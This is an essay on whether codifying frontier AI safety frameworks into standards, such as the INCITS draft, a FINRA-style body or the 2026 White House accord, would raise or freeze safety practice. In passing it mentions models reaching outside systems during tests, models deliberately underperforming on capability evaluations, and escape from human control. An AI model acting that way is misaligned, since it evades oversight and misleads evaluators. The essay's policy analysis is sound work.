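# Would a Frontier AI Safety Standard Raise Practice or Freeze It?

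## What would be codified, who is drafting, and what "floor" and "ceiling" mean

Frontier AI safety standards are shared written requirements for companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, known as frontier models. Several are in preparation. They draw on policies that individual developers began publishing in 2023 about how they would detect and contain severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons or large-scale hacking. Standards bodies, the companies and the US government are now trying to codify these policies, which means turning practices that some developers follow voluntarily into written requirements that many share.

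People disagree about whether codification would help. Supporters expect a shared minimum to bind the least careful developers now and to rise later. Critics expect it to lock in today's weak commitments and certify them as adequate. A more cautious group would write standards only for methods that specialists already agree on. Much of the argument depends on what kind of document people have in mind, and the proposals differ considerably.

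### What a frontier safety framework contains

A frontier safety framework is a developer's own published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. It sits on top of the company's ordinary risk management. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes it as an extra layer of scrutiny for the largest-scale harms, whose writers must also prepare for capabilities that have not yet emerged. (The Forum is an industry body that OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic founded in 2023.)

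Most of these documents make conditional commitments because the danger may not exist yet. If a model has a certain dangerous ability, the company will have certain safeguards in place first. The developer names a few risks, usually chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and often the model's escape from human control. For each risk, it sets a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which those safeguards are required. A threshold for biology might be that the model gives real help in making a weapon to someone with only basic scientific training. The developer then commits to evaluations, which are tests of how close a new model is to each threshold. Some are question sets, and others are simulated attacks or trials in which people attempt a task with and without the model.

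If a model reaches the threshold, the company applies safeguards. Some, such as filters that block dangerous requests, stop users from getting harmful output. Others protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, since a thief who copied them could run the model without the filters. The last part of the framework covers who reads the test results, who may approve a release and whom the company informs. In most frameworks, the company's own leadership makes the final decision.

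Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, went through the sequence in May 2025. It had not established that Claude Opus 4 had reached its threshold for chemical and biological weapons, but it could not rule this out, so it released the model with the stricter safeguards. The framework covered what to do in cases of doubt, which is a large part of its use. Anthropic also set the threshold itself and judged the result of its own test.

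The first frameworks appeared in late 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI a first version of its Preparedness Framework. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published a primer on these frameworks at about the same time. The idea spread in May 2024, when sixteen companies at an AI summit in Seoul signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary pledge to publish such a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They promised to name the thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable without safeguards, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

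Twelve companies had published frameworks by 2025, which the Frontier Model Forum took as a sign of growing industry consensus. The companies do agree on publishing this kind of document, but that is weaker evidence that they agree on its content, since two companies can both publish thresholds and set them at very different levels. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores what the twelve frameworks commit each company to do, using 65 weighted criteria across risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance. It also notes that new legislation increasingly builds the frameworks into its reporting requirements, so that outsiders can hold a company to a document it wrote for itself.

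Company policies also draw on public rules. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for a hypothetical developer, with sample wording and blanks to fill in. METR based it mainly on the safety chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and secondarily on companies' published frameworks, so a developer that starts from the template gets a policy that regulators have already shaped.

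### What a consensus standard is

A consensus standard is a document of requirements or guidance that interested parties agree on under the rules of a recognised standards body. In the United States, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits the organisations that write these documents. International standards come from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which run a joint committee on AI.

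ISO and IEC define "consensus" as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. It does not require unanimity. Under ANSI's rules, anyone with a direct and material interest may take part, and no single interest may dominate. The group circulates a draft, votes, and has to consider written objections and try to resolve them. The public can comment, and participants can appeal if they think the group broke the procedure.

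Under these rules, a single developer cannot veto a requirement in a safety minimum, but a requirement that several large developers persistently oppose is unlikely to survive. The wording that does survive tends to be close to what the participants already do, so much depends on who takes part. Standards work takes months of unpaid meetings, and companies can spare staff for it more easily than universities or charities can.

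The group may also agree on any of several kinds of requirement. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that risk management works at several levels, beginning with high-level principles and processes, and that a standard can set requirements at any of them.

A process requirement prescribes an activity, such as "Before each release, test the model for its ability to help with biological weapons, and record the method and the result." An auditor can check compliance from the records. A developer could carry out the test faithfully, get an alarming result and still comply, unless another clause specifies what to do next.

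A performance requirement prescribes a result and leaves the method open. For example, a rule might require a model's safeguards to withstand forty hours of attack by a team of skilled testers without yielding usable instructions for a weapon. This kind of requirement is the most closely tied to safety and the hardest to write, because the drafters need a measurement that different laboratories can repeat and that remains valid for next year's model.

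A management-system standard prescribes how an organisation sets policy, assigns duties and reviews itself. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is such a standard for AI. A company that meets it can obtain a certificate of conformity from a third party. The certificate covers how the company manages its AI work, so a developer with a well-run safety office could legitimately hold one even if its model were dangerous.

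Real documents mix all of these, but people who argue about "a standard" often have different kinds in mind. If a supporter imagines forty hours of expert attack and a critic imagines a certified committee structure, that difference may account for most of their disagreement.

### The drafts under way

The US project is INCITS 594202x, *Information Technology—Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI*. INCITS, the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards, is an ANSI-accredited standards developer. ANSI's notice of 16 June 2026, *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management*, invited industry, government, academia and civil society to join. The project covers risks particular to the most advanced general-purpose systems, including advanced cyber and biological threats, at every stage of risk management. That wording suggests a process or management-system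 document more than a set of performance levels, though the drafters could still add such levels.

The Frontier Model Forum publicly supports the project. In the notice, its executive director, Chris Meserole, promises that the standard "will ensure that frontier AI risk management keeps pace with the technology itself." He was due to moderate a session on the subject at ANSI's summit in Denver on 29 July, with speakers from Microsoft, the US standards institute NIST, and the University of California, Berkeley. By then the Forum had spent two years writing about the parts of a framework. Its *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* lists papers on components, thresholds, capability assessments and evaluation practice from July 2024 to June 2025, and includes standardised evaluation protocols among its aims. INCITS committee members looking for a starting text would find much of it in these papers.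 That is a practical advantage, but it is also why critics worry about a standard drafted from the developers' own practice.

International work is at an earlier stage. The joint ISO/IEC committee on AI, SC 42, has a preliminary work item on the safety of AI models, systems and applications. A preliminary item covers a subject that is not yet ready for a formal proposal, so it may not lead to a standard. Its leader, James Gealy, comes from outside the large developers. According to Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026), he works for SaferAI, a French non-profit that models AI risks, after fifteen years in spacecraft testing and operations. He also co-edits the European standard on AI risk management and edits a draft ISO/IEC standard on benchmarking and red teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its faults) for language models. The red-teaming draft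 belongs with the process requirements because it concerns how to test a model.

A third effort would bypass the existing standards bodies. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published an essay calling for a US-led AI standards body modelled on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. FINRA is a private, industry-funded organisation that writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects them and fines them, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, reports that the new body would vet frontier models before release and could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the models became too dangerous. Hassabis wanted industry to provide most of the funding for expert staff and the computing power for large-scale tests.

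Unlike an INCITS committee, such a body would employ its own testers, so it could set performance requirements and check them itself, and it could change a test without a round of ballots. It would not be bound by a standards body's rules on balance and appeal unless its founders adopted them. FINRA's power rests on a statute that requires most brokers who deal with the public to join. An AI body without such a law could bind only the companies that joined, and those are unlikely to be the ones that supporters of a minimum worry about most.

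Leaders at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI took up the idea. The Hassabis essay prompted their talks, which began before the public alarm over AI safety in September 2026, according to CNN reporting cited in Rubio-Licht's *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that confirmation along with an objection from Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, who had accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails, but wrote that "the dispute is over who writes them" and over who gets to take part. Cohere is itself one of the twelve companies that have published a framework and whose practice a standard would codify.

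### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six companies signed a two-page voluntary agreement at the White House. The document is titled the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, but Trump published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "Super Intelligence" here simply means AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. All six companies already had frameworks. Microsoft and Amazon also have frameworks but did not sign.

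*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the agreement's four commitments as layers. First, each company will run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their makers intend) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The company must also ensure that its models do not hack into systems or gain access to them in unintended ways, a clause that followed disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached outside systems during tests. Second, an internal team will check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems found. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator will assess the same two points. Fourth, an independent board committee will receive the reports and oversee the fixes.

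This is almost entirely a management system standard. Only the clause on hacking names a result, and it includes no measure of that result. The auditor's task is also narrow. In the passages quoted at length in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the auditor assesses whether controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". The company decides what its controls are intended to do, so controls intended to do little can pass.

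The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and the text allows that codifying the measures in law may eventually make sense. Meanwhile, nothing compels them to comply. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no announced means of enforcement. Zuckerberg told reporters it was "a start". Whether it proves to be one depends on having a ratchet, an arrangement that makes requirements easy to tighten and hard to loosen, and the September text doesn't include one.

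Dates came in December, after the companies met the administration's task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who earlier headed the Securities and Exchange Commission, FINRA's supervisor. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists what each company promised. By 31 December 2026 it will form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it will have "minimum internal standards" for those controls in place, and it will aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee. The pledges remain voluntary, and no date binds the auditors to finish their work. (The December list has SpaceX in place of xAI; Musk runs both.)

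The "minimum internal standards" are minimums that each company sets for itself, not a consensus standard. No standards body has drafted them, outsiders had no right to comment or appeal, and one company's minimum need not match another's. Six companies could fully meet the January deadline with six different levels of protection, each as low as the company chose.

The minimums that companies write for themselves this winter may still become the first draft of a shared standard. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Clayton may permit industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, which would bring the accord close to the Hassabis proposal. Londono (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, also sees the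 accord as a path towards a standard for self-regulation, and welcomes it in many respects. If the accord does lead to such a standard, the companies' minimums will have considerable influence on it, because six firms will already have staff, auditors and procedures built around them.

### Floors and ceilings

The terms "floor" and "ceiling" come from American preemption law, which governs when federal law displaces state law. *Asymmetrical Regulation*, William Buzbee's 2007 article in the New York University Law Review, examines the distinction. A federal floor sets a minimum that states may exceed, while a federal ceiling forbids them to demand more. The Clean Air Act has both. States may set stricter limits than the federal ones for factories and power plants, but only California may write its own limits for new cars, which other states may then copy.

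Buzbee argued that floors and ceilings are less alike than the words suggest. A so-called ceiling is usually a single federal standard that nobody may undercut or exceed, which removes other institutions that might have caught and corrected a mistake. Under a floor, if the federal minimum turns out to be too low or out of date, a state can act without waiting for the federal government.

In the AI debate, "floor" and "ceiling" have a wider sense. Buzbee's ceilings bind governments, and a carmaker was always free to build a cleaner car than the law required. For AI standards, the main worry is about the developers themselves. A floor here is a minimum that binds those below it and leaves others free, and motivated, to do more. A ceiling is a requirement that in effect becomes the most anyone does, because going further brings no reward or a rule bars it.

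Suppose a standard requires safeguards that withstand ten hours of expert attack. Without it, one developer would have built safeguards that last forty hours and another would have built ones that last two. The standard raises the second developer to ten. If the first stays at forty, the average rises from 21 hours to 25 and the standard has worked as a floor. If the first relaxes to ten, the average falls to 10, although the weakest safeguard has improved fivefold. That improvement matters most if any developer's model could do serious harm. If only the first developer's model is capable enough, relaxing its safeguards leaves things worse than they would have been without the standard.

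The careful developer in this example cut back to the minimum even though no law prohibited it from doing more. Customers, insurers and officials may see only whether a company has the certificate. If so, the extra thirty hours cost money and delay a release without adding anything a buyer can see.

A floor can also become a ceiling because nobody updates the text. Ten hours of attacks by experts may be a serious test one year and a trivial one two years later, when attackers have better tools and the model behind the safeguards can do more harm. The requirement is then strictly a weaker floor, but it becomes a ceiling for developers and officials who keep treating the published number as the measure of adequate care.

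Law can produce the same result. A federal statute might adopt the standard and forbid states to ask for more, which is the case Buzbee describes. Or it might discourage going beyond the standard without forbidding it, for instance through a safe harbour, a rule that shields a firm from some liability if it followed a named standard.

These failures can occur separately, and fixing one may not fix another. Even if a committee revised its standard every year, a developer could still do only what certification requires. Public grades for safety above the minimum might encourage that developer to do more, but they would not restore a state's power to require more once Congress had taken it away.

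## The case for writing a minimum standard now

People who want a standard soon usually start by pointing out that a company can easily loosen a safety policy it wrote for itself, even a year after publishing it. Some developers have promised little, and a shared minimum would bind them too. It would also reduce the disadvantage a company faces when it is more careful than its rivals, and give outside auditors common criteria to check against. If the first version is too weak, a later one can be stricter.

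This argument comes partly from the companies and their industry body, partly from legislators, and partly from researchers who wrote before any developer had published a framework.

### Keeping promises under competition

In September 2025, Anthropic became the first large AI company to endorse SB 53, a California bill that makes the largest developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It worried mainly that, as models became more powerful, developers could face "growing incentives to dial back their own safety and disclosure programs" (quoted in McKay, *Anthropic backs California's New AI safety Bill, SB 53*). *Anthropic Backs SB 53* (Ticong, 2025) summarises the company's reasoning that a legal duty would stop rivals from rolling back their commitments to gain an edge.

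OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company adjust its safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race*. The clause makes some sense for a single company, because holding back one model does little good if an equally dangerous one is already on sale. But if several companies adopted it, one careless release could lead them all to loosen their safeguards.

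*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) collects passages in which the three leading developers all acknowledge that they depend on one another. Anthropic calls safety "a collective action problem". Google DeepMind expects its framework to protect society effectively only if all the relevant organisations provide similar protection. OpenAI considers marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what other products already make possible.

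A common rule changes each company's incentives. Suppose proper testing takes six weeks. If only one company does it, its rivals gain six weeks of sales. If every company has to do it, the work costs as much as before, but no company falls behind its rivals. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, made this argument in a California State Senate press release, which describes the bill as turning voluntary commitments into law "to establish a level playing field".

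OpenAI raised the point again on 30 November 2026 in *People must remain in control of the future*, its proposal for shared safety standards. It wanted to keep more cautious companies from falling behind faster ones, Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*. On the same day Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that his company would delay the initial training of its next models by at least six weeks to make them safer, though no rule required its rivals to wait.

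However, a minimum removes this disadvantage only up to the level it sets. If the rule requires six weeks of testing, a company that wants to test for twelve is still at a disadvantage against competitors that stop at six.

### Reaching the developers that promise least

Published frameworks differ even in their basic parts. METR compared twelve of them in 2025, and Anterola and colleagues report its counts. All twelve had some accountability mechanism, nine stated conditions for halting deployment, and eight stated conditions for halting development. Nine set capability thresholds, so three companies had published a framework without the thresholds that are supposed to trigger everything else. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise finds that frameworks "vary substantially in scope, thresholds, and enforceability".

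Amodei told KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, that Anthropic already did the testing and disclosure that SB 53 required while growing fast and making a profit, so other large companies could do the same. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that a minimum would cripple the industry. But the law would cost Anthropic little and its less careful rivals more, which is a good reason to check his claim, though it doesn't show that the claim is wrong.

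Supporters can point to the Seoul pledge, which set a deadline of February 2025 for companies' safety frameworks. Companies announced more than half of the frameworks counted in the *International AI Safety Report 2025* that year. The shared written promise may have prompted slower companies to act, although European rules and American state bills were also putting pressure on them.

Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors argued in 2022, before the first frameworks appeared, that technical standards spread good practice from the organisations that develop it to the rest of an industry, and that they prepare the ground for law. Most standards are voluntary, but *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) explains that their criteria can become binding when policymakers cite them in regulation. A legislature that needed to act quickly could then adopt a text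 that engineers had already debated, instead of drafting technical rules itself.

### Giving auditors shared terms

An auditor would struggle to compare two developers today because companies define their risk thresholds differently. Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks depends on how much extra harm a model would be expected to cause. OpenAI's depends on what the model can do, such as automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could therefore cross OpenAI's "High" threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's framework of February 2026 has no cyber threshold. Companies also often rely on private tests, so even when a threshold is clear, an outsider cannot easily tell whether a model has crossed it.

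Their remedy is a common minimum together with a shared way of measuring, which would leave any company free to be stricter. For misuse, they propose expected harm as the common unit. For each type of attack, this is

*expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success*.

An assessor works this out with and without the AI model and adds up the differences across all types of attack. The assessor then has to adjust the total for how the company releases the model. General access through the company's own service counts as 1, access for selected customers counts as less than 1, and publishing the weights can count as more than 1, because users can then copy the model and remove its protections.

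Suppose, using invented figures, that criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $20 million a year. If a model raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%, the expected harm rises to $45 million, so the model adds $25 million. If restricting the model to selected customers multiplies that added harm by 0.2, it falls to $5 million. Two companies with quite different wording could compare their thresholds on this scale, and an auditor could challenge any of the numbers.

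The method works better for some dangers than for others. For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues produce estimates, but they chose many of the inputs themselves for illustration. For biology, they find the evidence too thin to support a number. For AI that automates AI research, they ask whether a model pushes the rate of AI progress above its previous trend, instead of estimating expected harm. They say this test already covers the language of all three companies.

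The Frontier Model Forum (2025) made a more modest request when it commented on a testing standard that NIST was drafting. It asked for separate guidance on advanced general-purpose AI, based on practices that had emerged from the companies' frameworks, and for the draft to go on to the ISO/IEC committee. The Forum contrasted these models with a program that detects pneumonia in X-rays. Such a program takes one kind of image and gives one kind of answer, so a tester knows what could go wrong. A general-purpose model may have abilities that nobody specified in advance, and its testers first have to work out who might misuse it and how. On this view, an auditor using a standard for ordinary AI products could complete every check and still miss the main danger.

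Companies are also helping to set up such checks. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes the Appia Foundation, which the company helped to found and which will turn standards into criteria that third parties can assess. The 2026 safety report found no standardised external audits of frontier frameworks, so this work would fill a gap.

### Starting low and tightening later

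Anthropic's position on legislation shows how supporters expect a minimum standard to rise. In 2024 California was considering SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill than SB 53, which the governor later vetoed. Anthropic saw "very little downside" in requiring every covered company to adopt a safety plan, with the details left to the company, and to be honest about it, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). But Amodei later told KQED that the bill's precise tests would have been too rigid and quickly outdated. SB 53 suited Anthropic better because it was more flexible, though the company still asked for more detail about testing and for rules that could change with the technology.

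By June 2026, Anthropic wanted more than the state transparency laws it had supported. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls transparency alone "no longer sufficient". Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei now wanted compulsory testing and auditing, and a government able to block or reverse the release of models that failed.

OpenAI moved in the same direction. Lehane (2026), who runs the company's global affairs, endorses four more California bills in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, including some the company had earlier declined to support, and gives the recent jump in capabilities as the reason. Lehane also wants the states to converge on common safeguards that Congress could later adopt, and adds that "harmonization does not mean freezing requirements in place."

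A modest law in 2025 did not stop either company from asking for a tougher one in 2026. This is some evidence against the fear that a weak first step leaves little support for a stronger one. But it is evidence about what companies say in public, and a consensus standard gets stricter only when its committee reopens the text and agrees on the change.

### Raising the weakest and holding the strongest

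A minimum standard would require laggards, the companies that fall below it, to do more. It would do less to prevent backsliding if it were set well below a careful company's current practice, because that company could lower its own standards a long way before reaching the minimum. Supporters often speak as if one rule would both bind laggards and prevent backsliding.

By METR's count, nine of twelve companies have frameworks that state conditions for halting deployment. If a standard required every framework to state such conditions, the other three companies would have to add them, but the nine could greatly weaken theirs and still comply.

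Preventing backsliding requires a different kind of clause. One option is to set the minimum near the best current practice, but the companies below that level would probably resist it in committee. Another is to hold each company to whatever it has published, as SB 53 does. That catches a developer that quietly ignores its own framework, but the developer can still openly rewrite it, and the rule requires little of a company that promised little. A standard could go further and make a company justify any loosening to an outside body before it takes effect. The Anthropic argument about competition depends on a clause of this kind, which a bare minimum would not include.

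In a reply to O'Keefe and co-authors, Peter Cihon, who wrote an early report on AI standards in 2019, agreed that standards spread good practice and can lead to regulation. But he thought standards had difficulty influencing the organisations where new practice begins, because they are usually used to spread that practice to everyone else. He did not consider the difficulty insurmountable. He suggested that it could make sense to create a dedicated standards body that drew on people concerned about alignment, and to survey experts regularly on which practices were mature enough to standardise.

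This is a large concession for frontier AI. In many industries the most advanced firm is also the safest, and the danger comes from firms that lag behind. But the most advanced AI developer may have both the best safety team and the most dangerous model. A standard that does not change that developer's practices could improve practice at several other companies without reducing the largest risk.

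### Whether it is too early

Critics object that nobody yet knows enough to write a good standard. Supporters reply that waiting has risks too. Lehane accepts that no first step will be perfect but holds that "the greater risk now is waiting too long to take one." *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, warns that acting too early could entrench ineffective policies and acting too late could leave society exposed. It recommends starting with rules that produce evidence, by having companies disclose what they do and giving public bodies the means to verify it.

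Writing safety practices down also exposes them to criticism. Anterola and colleagues could find the gaps between three companies' cyber thresholds only because the companies had published their wording. A practice that exists only as a habit inside one company may disappear when the staff who follow it leave, and outsiders cannot compare it with others or suggest changes. Britain's AI Security Institute takes a similar approach but does not ask for standards to be compulsory. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it offers to help developers establish best practice that could later inform formal standards.

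This is a good reason to write practices down, but it does not settle how demanding the first standard should be. A standard that leaves the details to each company, as Anthropic preferred in 2024, is unlikely to become outdated, but it does little to constrain companies with weaker practices or to equalise costs between rivals. Exact tests would do both, but Amodei expected them to become outdated. The most plausible case is therefore for a standard that combines fixed duties to test, publish and admit auditors with technical details that a committee can replace quickly.

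### What has to be true

The case for writing a minimum standard now holds only if competition is strong enough that careful developers would cut back on safety without one. The leading companies have to be able to agree on a standard that requires more than the weakest of them does today. Once it exists, the careful companies have to stay above it, or at least give up less safety than the others gain. Auditors have to detect poor safeguards as well as poor paperwork, and committees have to tighten the requirements about as fast as models improve. Courts and legislatures have to treat the standard as a minimum, so that a certificate does not excuse carelessness and a state can still require more.

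## The case that a standard now would certify weak safety practice

Some opponents of an early standard want stricter safety rules than its supporters do. They agree that companies can loosen their own policies and that competition pushes them to. But they think current practice lacks what is needed to show whether a model is safe enough to build, so a standard that codified it would give it undeserved authority.

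Few of these critics have written directly about consensus standards. They object to company frameworks, audits and voluntary rules, and some would welcome a standard if other people paid for it or wrote it.

### What the frameworks leave out

In 2025, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed five companies' frameworks in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. They wrote it for a series run by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of very advanced AI, but the views are their own. They think a company should estimate how likely it is to overlook a dangerous ability, miss it in testing or fail to contain it, and state how much risk remains after all safeguards and how much it will accept. None of the five frameworks gave such estimates or described a process for producing them.

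Testing does not fill this gap, because a test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. If a model fails a hacking test, that shows only that those testers could not get it to succeed with the tools they had. A user with better tools might, and a capable model might deliberately underperform. Collman and colleagues complain that companies nevertheless treat a result below the threshold as proof that the ability is absent. Anthropic's March 2025 policy also left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because the company did not yet understand the danger well enough. The three critics answer that a poorly understood danger should still count toward the total risk.

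SaferAI's *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compared AI with other hazardous industries and reached a similar conclusion. It found that the early frameworks had no well-defined risk tolerance, no numerical assessment of risk and no systematic search for unfamiliar dangers. American aviation rules, by contrast, limit catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that Britain's nuclear industry treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. A capability threshold sets no such limit, because it doesn't specify how much risk may remain once safeguards are in place.

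AI developers lack the decades of operating records that aviation and nuclear engineers base their numbers on. Collman and colleagues still want developers to give numbers, even guesses, because outsiders could then dispute them. Some details of their review are out of date because in April 2025 OpenAI replaced the framework they examined. But the gaps were still wide that December, when SaferAI assessed twelve frameworks and found a median score of 18%.

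### Settling for what the least willing accept

Consensus rules give weight to the developers least willing to accept a requirement. Suppose five developers would accept, at most, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 40 hours of expert attack as the test of a model's safeguards. By majority vote they would adopt ten hours, because three of the five can live with it. If the committee could override one persistent objector but not two, it would have to stop at five. (The figures are invented, and a real committee has other members too.)

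Reluctant companies can also decline to adopt a voluntary standard at all, so the drafters have to write something those companies will sign.

The drafters might also agree on wording that lets the requirement weaken over time. Several companies measure a new model's risk against what competitors already offer, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that this could allow the whole industry to weaken its standards together. If a standard let each release be 5% more dangerous than the most dangerous model on the market, ten releases in a row could raise the accepted level of risk by 63% without any company breaking the standard, whereas a fixed limit like the nuclear one would stay the same.

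Supporters reply that competition can also push companies to weaken their safety practices when there is no common rule, which is why Anterola and colleagues want a shared minimum. They add that outsiders can at least contest a published text. But a critic who shows that five hours is too short still has to persuade the developers who would accept no more than five.

### Who writes the draft

Developers employ most of the people who know how to assess frontier models. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) argues that people gain this expertise by building the systems, so outsiders fall further behind every year. The organisations with the strongest interest in lenient standards therefore have the most influence over what standards require.

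Weak safety practice can become normal without anyone acting in bad faith. The term "normalisation of deviance" comes from research on the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986. Engineers had seen and recorded erosion in the rocket seals for years, but each safe flight made the next one easier to approve. An outsider can measure such drift in an established industry against its older norms, but frontier AI has none. Barkett and colleagues therefore argue that industry practice becomes the baseline, and that practices a mature field would reject "simply become the standard". On this account, a committee that codified today's practice would write any drift that had already occurred into the standard.

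The paper explains how drift could happen better than it shows that drift has happened. It studies three disasters, chosen because investigators documented them thoroughly, but no comparable organisations that avoided one. It acknowledges that changes to company frameworks are also consistent with learning. It suggests checking whether revisions follow new safety information, which would point to learning, or competitors' moves, which would point to drift.

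Ro Khanna (2026), who represents Silicon Valley in Congress, says that Mark Zuckerberg drafted and circulated the White House accord, but he gave no source. He objected that "we do not let airlines certify their own planes". But Barkett and colleagues recount that Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis and certification work on the 737 MAX on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and that FAA managers overruled agency engineers who raised concerns. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019. The FAA had the legal authority to refuse, but it had come to rely on Boeing's work.

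Companies can also gain influence by funding their own evaluators. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Council on Foreign Relations, July 2026) responds to the Hassabis proposal for an industry-funded body. In it, Vinh Nguyen, former chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, Elham Tabassi, former chief AI adviser at NIST, and Kat Duffy compare such companies to bond issuers that pay for their own credit ratings. A rating agency that rates harshly risks losing the customer, and this arrangement damaged public trust in ratings during the 2008 financial crisis.

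They would separate three jobs: writing the specifications that define "safe" and "tested", building the testing infrastructure, and carrying out the evaluations. Only neutral, non-industry money would fund the specifications, while AI companies would fund shared testing tools, perhaps through an engineering body such as MLCommons. They treat the new institution's unresolved problems as design requirements rather than reasons to delay it.

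Taken strictly, their rule would also stop developers from paying staff to sit on a drafting committee, which is how companies normally take part in standards work. The committee would need experts from elsewhere, but the same article warns that expertise has increasingly moved into the private sector. A public fund could pay academics and former employees to attend, but someone would have to create it first.

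Standards bodies already have a partial defence against developer control. Under ANSI's balance rules, developers cannot outvote everyone else. FINRA, the model for the Hassabis proposal, requires public governors to outnumber industry representatives. But Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy note a continuing worry about "composition drift", in which public members' changing conflicts of interest pull a board away from public priorities. Balance also affects votes more than first drafts. A committee with many outside members may still spend most of its time amending text that developers supplied.

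Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) similarly recommends that G7 leaders accept AI executives' offer of a common standards framework, provided that governments and civil society join the process and the results are enforceable.

### Mistaking a certificate for safety

A customer who sees a certificate may assume that somebody has checked whether the product is safe. Siméon Campos of SaferAI raised this worry before most companies had a framework. Posting as simeon_c (2023), he argued in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* that these policies let companies oversell safety while delivering little of it. He thought even the name misled policymakers and proposed "Voluntary Safety Commitments" instead. A certificate would strengthen the impression of safety because it comes from an outsider.

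Professional auditors have made a more specific criticism of the White House accord's promise of independent assessment. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who may do this work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. An evaluator might help design a company's controls and then judge them. An evaluator might also agree to a narrow scope that leaves out the main risks, then issue a favourable report that customers mistake for an endorsement of the whole system.

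Patrick Sullivan also wants rules for auditors, in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026). He adds that a credible market would protect careful auditors from competitors who undercut them.

Both writers have a commercial interest in the answer. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance, and Sullivan is a vice-president at A-LIGN, which sells services for several security and AI standards. Strict qualifications could send business to established firms like theirs. But anyone can check the central complaint against the two-page accord, and others without that interest have reached similar conclusions. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

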